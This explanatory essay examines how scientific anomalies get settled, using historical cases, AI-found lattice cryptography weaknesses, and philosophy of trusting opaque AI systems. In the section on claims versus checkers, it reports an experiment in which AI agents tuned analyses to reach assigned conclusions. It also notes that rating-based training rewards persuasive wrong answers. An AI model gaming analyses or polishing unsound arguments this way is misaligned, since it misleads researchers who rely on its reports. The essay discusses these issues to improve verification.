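According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack does not break the standards and would take vastly more computation than known attacks. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the smallest versions. The panel used AI models to help make this estimate, so it may contain errors, but only an enormous one would change the conclusion.

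The attack still matters in theory because its cost grows slowly as the lattice gets larger. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an old attack on a lattice of size n takes 2 to the power n/2 steps and a new one takes

$$2^{\,20\,(\log_2 n)^2}$$

At n = 256, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one 2¹²⁸⁰, so the new one is useless. At n = 65,536, the old attack takes 2³²⁷⁶⁸ steps and the new one only 2⁵¹²⁰. The real standards keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength in another way, so the new attack remains slow against them.

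The panel expects others to improve the attack, but does not know whether this will make real systems easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to cryptography that resists quantum computers, using the strongest settings each application can support, and combining methods based on different mathematics. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026), who writes for the security company Trail of Bits, advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because changing their systems in a hurry is more likely to cause harm. Ryan expects experts to need weeks or months to decide what the result means.

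Anthropic also reported finding no better attacks on lattices without the special structure, and the other three papers strengthen the theory behind those lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group regards this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. But a failed search is convincing only if somebody searched hard, as Claude's early reports about AES showed. The panel has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent on each.

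### Yilei Chen's claim

Cryptographers had a similar scare in April 2024, when Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University published a paper claiming a fast quantum algorithm for learning with errors (LWE), a problem on which much of lattice cryptography depends. In *Quantum algorithms for LWE*, a discussion on a Lean forum, Robson, Dupuis and colleagues (2024) considered whether formal checking could help. By 16 April readers had noticed that Chen's paper required an impossible choice of parameters, and Chen had posted a correction. By 20 April a further error had been found, which Chen did not know how to fix.

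Frédéric Dupuis thought it was too early for a formal proof, which would make sense only once a result looked solid but some doubt remained. Lean also lacked the tools for reasoning about quantum algorithms, or even about ordinary ones. The cryptographers therefore checked the result by reading the paper, as mathematicians always have.

Readers could reject Chen's claim within days because a proof fails if it has one step that nobody can repair. Accepting it would have taken longer, since failing to find an error in a few days would not have shown that there was none. For Anthropic's papers, the Lean proofs had already settled most of the question of correctness, so reviewers could concentrate on the resources the attack required and what it meant for real systems. Chen's readers were also quick because experts could follow the paper. The same mistake might have taken much longer to find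 in a manuscript that was as hard to read as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and had no formal proof.

### Results that outsiders cannot test

All these checks require access to the result. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, which urged a faster move to the new standards. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect those standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

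Secrecy is reasonable because a published attack could help criminals before anyone had time to replace the vulnerable systems. Nobody was using HAWK, so Anthropic could tell its designers in June and publish everything in July. But outsiders can't tell how serious the new weaknesses are, or whether the two companies found the same ones. They also can't check whether the companies worked separately enough for one's finding to confirm the other's.

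Some indirect evidence supports the announcement. The government has acted on the reports, and both companies say they will move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. This suggests they believe the findings, although they could be mistaken.

If an attack is practical enough to run, its discoverers could demonstrate it without revealing how it works. An outside cryptographer would generate a new pair of keys, publish one and keep the other secret, and the discoverers would have to produce the secret key. If the full attack is still too slow, a weakened version of the system might serve, as it did for HAWK. The companies mention no such demonstration in their statement.

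## How long it took to settle anomalous claims, and why

Cryptographers rejected Yilei Chen's quantum algorithm within days, but geologists argued about continental drift for more than half a century. The table lists 16 surprising claims, roughly in order of how long they took to settle. We count from the public announcement of a claim until a body of experts, such as a journal, a review panel or a large collaboration, formally accepts or rejects it. If no such body ruled, we count until the evidence after which most specialists outside the original team treated the claim as settled.

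| Claim | Announced | Broadly settled | Verdict | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quantum algorithm quickly solves a problem behind lattice cryptography | April 2024 | Days later | False | Readers found an error that Chen could not repair |
| LK-99 superconducts at room temperature | July 2023 | August 2023 | Artifact | Pure crystals turned out to be insulators |
| A ceramic superconducts at a record temperature | September 1986 | December 1986 | Discovery | Two other laboratories made the material |
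| Fusion occurs in a jar | March 1989 | November 1989 | Rejected | The products of fusion were missing |
| Neutrinos outrun light | September 2011 | June 2012 | Artifact | Physicists found a loose cable and timed the neutrinos again |
| BICEP2 detected gravitational waves from the early universe | March 2014 | January 2015 | Artifact | Maps at other frequencies showed dust |
| N-rays exist | Early 1903 | September 1904 | Artifact | A visitor secretly removed the prism |
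| Each type of tumour has its own microbes | 2020 | 2024 | Artifact | Outsiders reanalysed the data |
| Crystals can have forbidden symmetries | November 1984 | 1991 | Discovery | X-ray measurements of larger samples |
| Some radio flashes come from other galaxies | 2007 | 2017 | Discovery | Astronomers traced a repeating source to its galaxy |
| Bacteria cause ulcers | 1982 | 1994 | Discovery | Antibiotics stopped ulcers from returning |
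| An unknown force slows the Pioneer spacecraft | 1998 | 2012 | Artifact | A model of the spacecraft's waste heat |
| Bacteria contain mesosomes | 1960 | About 1980 | Artifact | Microscopy without chemical preservatives |
| Too few electron neutrinos arrive from the Sun | 1968 | 2002 | Discovery | A detector that counted every type |
| Continents move | 1912 | Late 1960s | Discovery | Magnetic stripes on the ocean floor |
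| People lived at Monte Verde 14,500 years ago | Late 1970s | 1997, reopened in 2026 | Disputed | Visiting specialists accepted the age, but another team now rejects it |

Some of these dates depend heavily on the rule for calling a claim settled. Astronomers had found four more radio flashes by 2013, and someone who thought those were enough would count six years instead of ten. The rule is based on when experts agreed, and as Monte Verde shows, they may later change their minds.

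The 15 claims that remain settled took a median of about four years to settle. The median was 10 months for the nine that failed and 11 years for the six that held up. One likely reason for the difference is that a single serious error can be enough to refute a claim, while supporters have to rule out every plausible alternative to confirm it.

### Superconducting ceramics

In January 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, found signs of superconductivity in an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper at about 30 degrees above absolute zero (−243°C). This was about ten degrees higher than the previous record, set in 1973. They had been testing oxides since 1983, when hardly anyone else considered them promising.

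Their paper came out in September and attracted little notice. Other researchers had cited it only once by the end of the year (Gwynne 1987, *Early Citations Mark 1987 Nobel*). But groups in Tokyo and Houston read it and made the material themselves, and both presented their confirmation in Boston on 5 December (Physics Today, *Bednorz and Muller Win Nobel Prize for New Superconducting Materials*). The Tokyo group had also worked out which compound in the mixture was responsible and shown that it expels magnetic fields, a sign of superconductivity that does not depend on measuring resistance.

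By the end of December several groups had replaced the barium with strontium and observed superconductivity at about 40 degrees above absolute zero. In February 1987 Paul Chu of Houston announced a related material that superconducted above 90 degrees, and Chinese and Japanese physicists soon reported the same independently. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that year.

Physicists accepted high-temperature superconductivity without knowing how the materials worked, and many theorists doubted that the established mechanism could operate at 90 kelvin. The missing explanation caused little delay because many laboratories could make the ceramics and test them. The makers of LK-99 also published a recipe, and other laboratories concluded just as fast that it was not a superconductor.

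### Quasicrystals

On 8 April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist working at NIST, passed electrons through an alloy of aluminium and manganese. They formed a pattern that looked the same after every tenth of a turn. Crystallographers thought no crystal could do this. They took it for granted that the atoms in a crystal repeat at regular intervals, and a rotation by an angle θ can map such an arrangement onto itself only if 2 cos θ is a whole number. Halves, thirds, quarters and sixths of a turn meet this condition, but for a tenth of a turn

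$$2\cos 36^\circ \approx 1.618$$

Shechtman suspected twinning, in which several normal crystals grow together at different angles and their combined pattern can imitate a forbidden symmetry. He spent the afternoon looking for twins and found none. NIST's *The Nobel Moment* recounts that a journal immediately rejected the paper he later wrote with his colleague Ilan Blech. A shorter version appeared in November 1984, after John Cahn, a leading materials scientist who had also blamed twins at first, joined as an author. Five weeks later, two theorists explained how atoms could be ordered in a pattern that never repeats.

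Many younger researchers took up the subject at once, but the International Union of Crystallography would not change its definition of a crystal based on electron measurements alone. It wanted X-ray measurements, which required larger samples, and French and Japanese researchers supplied them in 1987. The union's committee presented a new definition in 1991, according to NIST, or in 1992, according to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Adversity, Quasicrystals and a Nobel*. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, kept proposing more elaborate kinds of twinning and was still unconvinced when he died in 1994.

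The union had good reason to wait, since X-rays offered a second way to check the result and twinning was a real possibility. Its caution did little harm, because anyone could study the new materials in the meantime.

### Bacteria and ulcers

Delay did more harm to people with ulcers. In the early 1980s doctors mainly blamed excess stomach acid and believed bacteria could not survive in the stomach for long. Acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers, but the ulcers often came back.

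In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach sample. In 1982 he and Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, studied 100 patients and found the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 who had ulcers of the duodenum, just below the stomach. Thagard (1997) reports in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* that the Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected Marshall's paper for its 1983 meeting, although it accepted 59 of the 67 submissions.

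The 1982 study could not show whether the bacteria caused ulcers or merely thrived in people who had ulcers. Marshall swallowed the bacteria in 1984 and developed stomach inflammation, but it cleared up before an ulcer could form. Most infected people never get an ulcer. In *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (1997), the philosopher Paul Thagard calls the evidence in the mid-1980s meagre. Microbiologists were nevertheless more receptive than stomach specialists, who already had a theory and a treatment.

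The stronger evidence came from treating people. Between 1985 and 1987 Marshall and colleagues treated 100 patients who had both the infection and a duodenal ulcer. Within a year, ulcers returned in 84 per cent of those who still had the bacteria and 21 per cent of those who did not. The researchers had grouped patients by whether treatment cleared the infection, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Critics also pointed out that many patients had taken bismuth, which might heal ulcers by itself. Austrian researchers then ran a trial without bismuth and reported in 1993 that ulcers returned in 85 per cent of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and 2 per cent of those who also took antibiotics.

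In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health asked 14 experts with no public position on the question to hear 22 researchers from both sides. The panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, but many doctors were slow to follow. According to CDC's *History of Ulcer Diagnosis and Treatment*, a timeline from the US public health agency, about 75 per cent of ulcer patients in 1995 were still getting mainly acid-reducing drugs, and only 5 per cent were getting antibiotics.

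### Monte Verde

Tom Dillehay and colleagues began excavating Monte Verde, an ancient camp beside a creek in southern Chile, in the 1970s. Radiocarbon dating put the camp at about 14,500 years old, some 1,500 years older than the Clovis culture of North America. Most archaeologists at the time considered the Clovis people the first Americans. In 1997 a group of specialists, some of them sceptical, visited the site and accepted its age. By then a bulldozer had destroyed most of the camp, according to Archaeology Magazine, so they could inspect only remnants.

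In March 2026, Surovell, Méndez and colleagues published the first independent investigation of Monte Verde in nearly 50 years, *A mid-Holocene age for Monte Verde challenges the timeline of human colonization*. They concluded that the camp is between 4,200 and 8,200 years old. In their account, the creek cut into older ground and washed Ice Age wood onto the spot where people later camped. Radiocarbon shows when the wood grew, so old wood would make a young camp seem old. They also found a layer of volcanic ash, which they identified as 11,000 years old, and argue that it lies below the camp in the sequence of deposits.

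Several outside experts told Larson, for *When did humans arrive in the Americas?* (2026), that the evidence was convincing. Waters, Halligan and colleagues disagree in *Geoarchaeological Assessment of the Suggested Middle Holocene Age for Monte Verde II* (2026). They point out that the same ash appears on a lower terrace, so the creek must have begun cutting its valley before the ash fell. Two samples of creek sand, about 18,100 and 14,300 years old, suggest that the water was already near its present level. Diggers also found over 400 animal fossils at the camp, but Surovell and colleagues found none in the older ground that supposedly supplied the wood.

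In August the original team and another group published more criticisms. Dillehay told Dunham (2026), in *Researchers defend older age of key archaeological site in Chile*, that nobody working at the camp had ever seen the ash. Todd Surovell said he remained confident in the result. The ash is probably the weakest part of his team's case, because they saw it in nearby exposures and had to infer its position relative to the camp.

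Nobody can repeat the original dig, because excavation destroys the deposits it uncovers. Independent laboratories could still date surviving objects that the creek is unlikely to have carried to the site. Seaweed would be a good choice, since the camp is 58 kilometres from the Pacific coast.

### What set the pace

Settling a claim involves waiting for somebody to attempt a good check, doing the check, and persuading other specialists to accept the result. At Monte Verde, most of the delay was spent waiting for a check, since Surovell first visited in 2022. For the solar neutrinos, the delay came mostly from doing the check, which required a new kind of detector. Microscopists had good evidence against mesosomes by the early 1970s but took about another ten years to give them up.

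Anomalous claims are settled sooner when the experiment is quick and cheap to repeat. Chemists could try cold fusion within hours, but researchers testing an ulcer treatment had to wait a year to see who relapsed. It also helps if a suitable second instrument already exists. The Planck satellite had mapped the dust before BICEP2's announcement, whereas physicists who doubted DAMA/LIBRA's yearly cycle had to build new detectors and run them for years.

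Access to samples and records mattered too. IBM's physicists in New York brought superconducting samples over from Zurich and began testing them within weeks, while the team that explained the Pioneer anomaly first spent years recovering old data and documents. Expertise can also be scarce. Shechtman recalled that there were thousands of electron microscopists in the world but few real experts, so few people could have recognised his pattern or judged it.

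None of this helps if nobody wants to do the check. Many researchers used the cancer microbiome data, but about three years passed before a team exposed the errors. Lack of access can't explain that delay, so the most likely cause is that researchers gained more by building on the data than by checking it. Researchers had more reason to check the superconducting ceramics, because a group had to reproduce the material before it could try to break the record.

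Checking is often poorly rewarded. The New York Times (2026) reports that Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, repeated an AI study and got different results, but a journal rejected her paper as not novel. The National Institutes of Health plans to offer grants for replications and start a journal to publish them. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of its institutes, doubts this will be enough unless universities also give credit for such work when they hire and promote.

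### The two costs of error

People who accept claims too easily will act on artifacts, and people who demand too much evidence will miss the benefits of discoveries. The right amount of evidence depends on which mistake is worse. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, B the loss from ignoring it if it is true, and C the loss from acting on it if it is false. Acting is the better choice when

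$$pB > (1-p)\,C \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Suppose a doctor in 1988 thought there was a 20 per cent chance that bacteria were causing a patient's ulcer. Suppose also, using made-up figures, that unnecessary antibiotics would do 1 unit of harm and that withholding them from a patient who needed them would do 20, through pain and relapses. Prescribing would then do less expected harm if the chance of a bacterial cause was above 1/21, or about 5 per cent, so the doctor should prescribe antibiotics even while thinking the theory is probably wrong.

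Suppose the doctor is also considering taking the patient off acid-reducing drugs. If the theory is false, the ulcer may bleed, a harm of 20 units. If it is true, staying on the drugs does only 1 unit of harm. Stopping them therefore makes sense only if the probability that the theory is true is above 20/21, or about 95 per cent. At 20 per cent, it is sensible to add the antibiotics and keep the acid-reducing drugs.

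A health agency might need stronger evidence than a single doctor would before recommending antibiotics, because giving them to millions of people encourages resistant bacteria. But it shouldn't wait for certainty either. Stomach specialists in the mid-1980s could reasonably doubt Marshall's theory, but they had much less reason to object to testing a cheap treatment for a common disease.

### Whether the remembered cases are typical

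The table is not a fair sample because it contains claims that people remember. It leaves out DAMA/LIBRA's cycle, whose cause nobody has identified, and the A-Lab's materials, which chemists still dispute. Many other unresolved claims have been forgotten.

Leaving out unresolved claims makes settlement look faster than it is. Suppose that for each of the 15 settled claims there is a forgotten one that has been open for at least 20 years. The median age of all 30 would then be at least 20 years, compared with four years for the 15 settled claims.

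Discoveries that everyone accepted immediately are also missing from the table, because nobody remembers them as anomalies. Their absence could explain much of the difference between the 11 years it took to settle claims that held up and the 10 months for those that failed. Readers can't use the table to estimate what share of surprising claims are true, either. The SCORE project is a better guide to that sort of question because its researchers sampled papers systematically. About half of those papers held up, but most of the sample made ordinary claims.

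Some discoveries never lead to a dispute. According to NIST, at least one other scientist had seen patterns like Shechtman's and filed them away. Microscopists had observed spiral bacteria in stomachs since the 1890s, and in 1975 two researchers reported bacteria alongside ulcers but misidentified them. Textbooks presumably still contain artifacts that nobody has recognized, so no historical list can include them.

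This objection weakens the averages more than the explanations of individual cases. For example, researchers needed larger samples before they could make X-ray measurements of quasicrystals, and that is true however many other cases historians have forgotten. The relative importance of cost, access and incentive is much less certain, because it might look different in a complete record.

### More claims than checkers

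AI systems can now produce claims much faster than people can check them. At least 432 of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came without Lean code. If two specialists spent a week each on every one of those papers, the reviews would take 864 weeks of work, or about 18 working years for one person.

How much longer it takes to check a claim than to produce it varies by subject. People took about four times as long to check Claude's attack on AES as Claude took to develop it. The attack on HAWK was easier to check because anyone could test it by running its code. In the life sciences, Claude agents found the ART system in less than a day, but weeks later biologists still did not know what it does. The SCORE project took years to repeat studies from 164 papers, while scientists publish more than ten million studies and other works a year.

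Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that the gap is widest where checking requires new measurements. A programming agent can run its code and correct it, but an agent that only analyses existing data can keep changing its methods until some pattern looks convincing. They gave two agents the same American health survey and told one to find a link between vitamin D and depression and the other to find none. Both succeeded. The first reported that people with 10 nanomoles more vitamin D per litre of blood scored 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire (p = 0.0006), while the second found a difference of practically zero.

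These results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent's 95 per cent interval ran from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher per 10 nanomoles. That range includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the link. A careful reader could notice this in minutes, but only by checking the numbers behind both agents' conclusions.

Fa and Culjak recommend that agents also try to refute each claim, and that journals require a package that reviewers can run. This would provide more checkers at little cost, although AI critics may make the same errors as the system that made the claim. For many claims about nature, somebody will still have to do an experiment.

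### Which AI claims to check first

When there are too many claims to check, people should spend their time where a check is most likely to prevent a costly mistake. Without a check, the best they can do is choose whichever option has the smaller expected loss, pB for ignoring the claim or (1 − p)C for acting on it. A perfect check would remove that loss. If it takes h hours, its value per hour is

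$$\frac{\min\big(pB,\ (1-p)\,C\big)}{h}$$

Suppose an AI system makes three surprising claims to a hospital. The figures below are invented, and losses and values are in thousands of dollars.

| Claim | Chance it is true | Loss if true but ignored | Loss if false but acted on | Value of a perfect check | Hours needed | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blood-pressure drug also slows kidney disease | 5% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
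| The pharmacy software doubles the dose of one drug | 30% | 1,000 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Patients admitted on Tuesdays recover slightly faster | 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.005 |

The hospital should check the software first, because that check takes only an hour. It should stop using the software during the check, because the threshold for stopping is only about 1 per cent. The kidney claim comes next and deserves far more hours in total. The claim about Tuesdays can wait indefinitely, because little depends on it.

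The probabilities are the hardest part to estimate. The SCORE team hoped AI could predict which studies would hold up, but its predictions were too inaccurate to rely on. Human experts were right about three-quarters of the time across 132 replications. If they were equally good at recognising sound and unsound studies, their verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 3, which is enough to help rank claims but not to establish an improbable one.

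The hospital can save hours by asking the system for evidence that is quick to check, such as code that runs. The hospital can also look for claims that depend on the same data, because one fault in a shared set of patient records could undermine hundreds of claims.

It should also check some claims chosen at random. If staff check only the claims they consider important or doubtful, they won't learn how often the system is wrong about the rest. If they checked 50 randomly chosen claims from the bottom of the list and found ten false, they would know that roughly a fifth of the claims they had left unchecked are wrong, and could adjust the probabilities in the ranking.

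## Whether the practices of science carry over to opaque AI systems

When hospital staff check a random sample of an AI system's claims, they treat the system much as a laboratory treats a new thermometer. They assume that methods scientists developed for instruments also work on systems whose reasoning nobody can fully follow. The argument for this assumption has four premises:

1. Someone who receives a conclusion from an opaque AI system is in the same position as an experimenter reading an instrument.
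2. Scientists have told real effects from artifacts without fully understanding their instruments.
3. They managed this because they had independent checks, their claims had consequences they could test, and enough people were able and willing to do the checking.
4. Some AI conclusions meet the same conditions.

If all of these are true, the practices should work for the AI conclusions that meet the conditions. Nothing follows about the rest.

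### Whether an AI system is like an instrument

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that scientists trust some instruments because of physics and others because of theory, and that neither reason applies to deep learning, the method behind most opaque AI systems. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle knocks an electron out of a gas atom, that electron frees others, and the counter registers the charge. If the voltage is high enough, this has to happen. A computer simulation follows a procedure that mathematicians have justified and that somebody could in principle carry out by hand, though it has no such physical link to the world. A deep-learning model also lacks this link, and nobody knows what general rules, if any, its calculations follow.

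That leaves the model's track record, which Duede considers insufficient by itself. Two models that score equally well on cases like their training data can behave very differently on other cases. Extreme cases are also common in much real-world data, so a test set will contain some and miss many. In a Cauchy distribution, one of Duede's examples, about one value in eight lies more than five times the median distance from the centre, compared with about one in 1,300 in a bell curve.

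Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, points out that training data become part of the measuring procedure, so two trained systems can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways. Someone who finds a mercury thermometer accurate at 20 and 80 degrees can rely on it at 50, because mercury expands smoothly. A network that estimates bone density accurately for 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds might still fail on 50-year-olds, and users have no theory that rules this out.

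These are good reasons to doubt that an AI system's calibration will hold in new conditions, but they don't make calibration useless, and Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning. Duede also gives examples of people using instruments that nobody understood. Seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain how lenses magnify, but Galileo kept improving his telescopes. People tested for acids with litmus centuries before modern chemistry. These tools were usable because glass and dye behaved consistently, whereas a neural network may treat two cases differently that look alike to its users.

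### When the origin of an idea does not matter

Whether an AI system resembles an instrument matters much less if something else establishes its conclusion. Duede's *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, where people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, where they support those ideas with evidence.

One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometry and its signature, a whole number that they calculate by algebra. Researchers trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Three of the measurements affected its predictions most, and the mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the slope. They found exceptions to their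 first conjecture, revised it and proved that for every knot K in a large class,

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the curved space around the knot, inj measures how narrow that space gets, and c is a constant. The proof does not rely on the network, so it would be equally valid if the network's output had been random.

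In another example, geophysicists wanted to know where aftershocks follow earthquakes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85. The researchers then found three physical quantities that accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede argues that the network's opacity doesn't matter, because the improved theory needs its own supporting evidence. That is right, but the quantities that explain the network's predictions may not explain aftershocks, because they might reproduce an error the network had learned from the earthquake records.

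Mizrahi argues in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction* that scientists should use opaque AI to generate ideas but not to justify them. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake eating its own tail. The dream was not evidence for the structure, and Mizrahi thinks an opaque AI's output is no better as evidence for an idea.

The rule that an idea's origin can't count as evidence for it is too strict. Nobody had tested Kekulé's dreams against known molecules, but an AI system can be tested this way. If it has correctly predicted the structures of 95 of 100 similar molecules, its prediction for the next one is evidence, just as a reading from a tested thermometer is. Mizrahi allows that an idea's origin can count if people assess it openly as part of the justification. A published test record would let them do so.

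### Whether anyone has to answer for the result

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, agrees that opacity is harmless when an AI system only suggests a hypothesis, but sees a problem when scientists use its answer as it stands. Researchers can't recheck everything their colleagues do, so they trust them to have followed accepted procedures honestly. Philosophers distinguish such trust from mere reliance, since a colleague who fakes data betrays you, while a climbing rope that snaps only disappoints you. In Koskinen's account, scientists who use an instrument they don't understand are trusting the people who built it. But even the developers of a large neural network can't follow everything relevant inside it, so Koskinen argues that nobody can take full responsibility for it.

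Peters (2024) replies in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that people can take responsibility for a system without understanding everything inside it, as long as they can design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable. Parents, for example, are responsible for what their three-year-old does even when they don't know why the child did it. Human researchers don't fully understand their own thinking either, so by Koskinen's standard nobody could take responsibility for a researcher's conclusions. Peters also worries that the standard would give AI companies an excuse when their products fail.

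The example of the child is weak because a parent who pays for a broken window accepts the blame but doesn't make the child's statements any more reliable. Scientists need somebody who can vouch for a result as well as somebody to blame.

Peters's comparison with researchers is stronger, although Koskinen anticipates it. Scientists ask a colleague for a public argument that others can examine, rather than relying on whatever went on in the colleague's head, and an opaque AI system may not be able to supply one. Peters answers that people often invent their reasons after reaching a conclusion, and that software can produce similar explanations for an AI system's outputs. But an explanation from a person or from software supports the conclusion only if somebody can check it.

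*Of opaque oracles* offers a better solution: relying on the system and trusting the people who tested it. Scientists need good evidence, collected by honest and competent researchers, that the system is reliable for a particular use. Nobody has to understand the whole network. Seventeenth-century astronomers were in a similar position. No lens maker could have explained the optics to them, but anyone could compare a telescope's view of a distant building with the building itself. The solution only works for uses like those the researchers tested.

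### Whether AlphaFold's predictions are knowledge

*Of opaque oracles* uses the example of AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. By 2020 biologists had determined about 170,000 protein structures, mostly by experiment. AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million, and most researchers who use a prediction don't test it first.

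Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, argues that three plausible claims can't all be true:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from principles that are also scientific knowledge.
- Nothing is scientific knowledge if no human being can get access to it.

Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they understand the laws that predict its return. Nobody knows what principle AlphaFold uses, if it uses one. Zakharova argues that AlphaFold's predictions can still be knowledge, against the objection that a hidden principle can't be knowledge and so neither can the predictions that depend on it. The argument draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that knowledge can belong to science as an institution without being in any individual's mind.

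For this to work, AlphaFold must have learned something like a general principle of protein folding. *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel, 2024) gives some support to that idea. Philosophers have long argued that the best explanation for the success of scientific predictions is that the theories behind them are roughly true, and the paper extends this argument to AI systems such as AlphaFold2. But successful prediction is weak evidence of a general principle. The model that learned from simulated planets, for example, used a different wrong law for each solar system.

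The second claim is easier to give up. Untested predictions could then be knowledge if they came from a process that people had tested well enough. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* objects that this shows only that the predictions are reliable. But reliability is what matters to most users, and it depends on what they want to know. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, cites a comparison of AlphaFold3's predictions with 74 experimental structures of receptors, proteins through which cells respond to outside signals. AlphaFold3 got the receptors' overall shape right but often misplaced the smaller molecules that bind to them. A biologist who needs the shape can use such a prediction with some confidence, while a chemist designing a drug to fit the receptor should test it first.

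### How AI systems differ from older instruments

Unlike a thermometer, an AI system is often trained on human ratings of its answers. If the raters can't spot a mistake, the training rewards a convincing wrong answer as much as a right one. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, report that people are more inclined to trust AI when a task seems objective and difficult and they have a lot of work to do. These conditions are common in science. Messeri and Crockett warn that researchers who treat AI as a colleague may think they understand more than they do.

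Human scientists also make mistakes and write to persuade, so science has long had to separate good results from good presentation. Some of its methods, such as blind tests, work however eloquent the claimant is. AI changes how much a reader can learn from presentation. Suppose 90 per cent of sound arguments look careful, compared with 30 per cent of unsound ones. A careful appearance then triples the odds that an argument is sound. If training raises the share of unsound arguments that look careful to 80 per cent, a careful appearance multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

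AI models also don't last long. Astronomers have used the Parkes telescope for decades, but AI companies often replace a model within months, and Mo notes that they can change one without telling its users. Results from the old version may not apply to the new one. Older instruments change too. At OPERA, a cable came loose years after physicists had calibrated their clock. The remedy for both is to test again. AI users can keep a private set of questions with known answers and try them on every new version. With 300 questions, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time will usually score between about 92 and 98 per cent, so the test would reveal a large decline but could miss a small one. Researchers who need a model that never changes can store a copy of one with downloadable weights.

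Finally, an AI system can't be held responsible for its errors. A scientist who makes false claims may lose a reputation or a job, and colleagues can ask how the work was done. An AI system has no career at stake, and its account of its own work may be wrong. The best reply is that thermometers can't be held responsible either, and that human accounts are also unreliable. Duede and Friedman point out that scientists are notorious for not knowing how they arrive at their discoveries. Laboratories can rely on thermometers because a person is responsible for checking them, and a person can take the same responsibility for an AI system, though this is harder when the system makes thousands of decisions that nobody watches.

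### Recording what AI agents do

Mo therefore proposes that research software automatically record what AI agents do as they work. It would store every prompt, output, setting and model version, and note which data support which conclusion. If somebody later found a fault in a dataset, the software could flag every result that depended on it. Agents would stop for human review at set points, such as when they move from exploring data to testing a hypothesis. Software would check everything. People would inspect a random sample and anything suspicious, and fully review high-stakes claims. Each paper would name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution.

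There is some evidence that keeping code and logs would help catch faulty work. In Luo and colleagues' tests of AI scientists, an AI auditor was much better at spotting faulty projects when it had these records as well as the papers. Mo acknowledges that keeping such records would cost money, which could put small laboratories at a disadvantage. It could also expose private data and discourage researchers from trying out unfinished ideas.

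Mo describes these records as a technical substitute for social accountability. They can replace questioning quite well, since a complete log is better evidence of what somebody did than that person's memory. But because records can't give the system a reason to be careful, a lot depends on whether the named person has enough time to check the work and faces consequences for approving it carelessly.

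Mo also argues that AI can't solve the problem by checking other AI, because people would then have to verify the checker, and so on until they reached human judgement. This is too pessimistic for some subjects. In mathematics the checks can end with a small proof-checking program, and in physics they can end with a measurement.

### When a mark of credibility outgrows its purpose

People may come to treat complete logs and high test scores as marks of credibility. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that scientists tend to take a measure designed for one purpose, describe it in grander terms and then use it for another. Librarians, for example, originally used the journal impact factor to decide which journals to buy. People began calling it a measure of scientific impact, and then used it to judge individual papers and researchers.

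Lee's main example is a set of AI models that predict whether studies will replicate. Their developers trained them on 96 psychology studies, and in later tests the models were right 65 to 78 per cent of the time. For training, a study counted as replicated if the team repeating it judged the replication successful, which usually meant that the repeat was also statistically significant. The developers then suggested using the models to improve confidence in findings, which is a different purpose from predicting replication.

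A repeat can fail by this standard and still strengthen a claim. Suppose a study finds an effect of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.15, and a smaller repeat finds 0.40 with a standard error of 0.25. The repeat is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so it isn't significant. But if the results are combined in proportion to their precision, the standard error falls to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/0.15^2 + 1/0.25^2}} \approx 0.13$$

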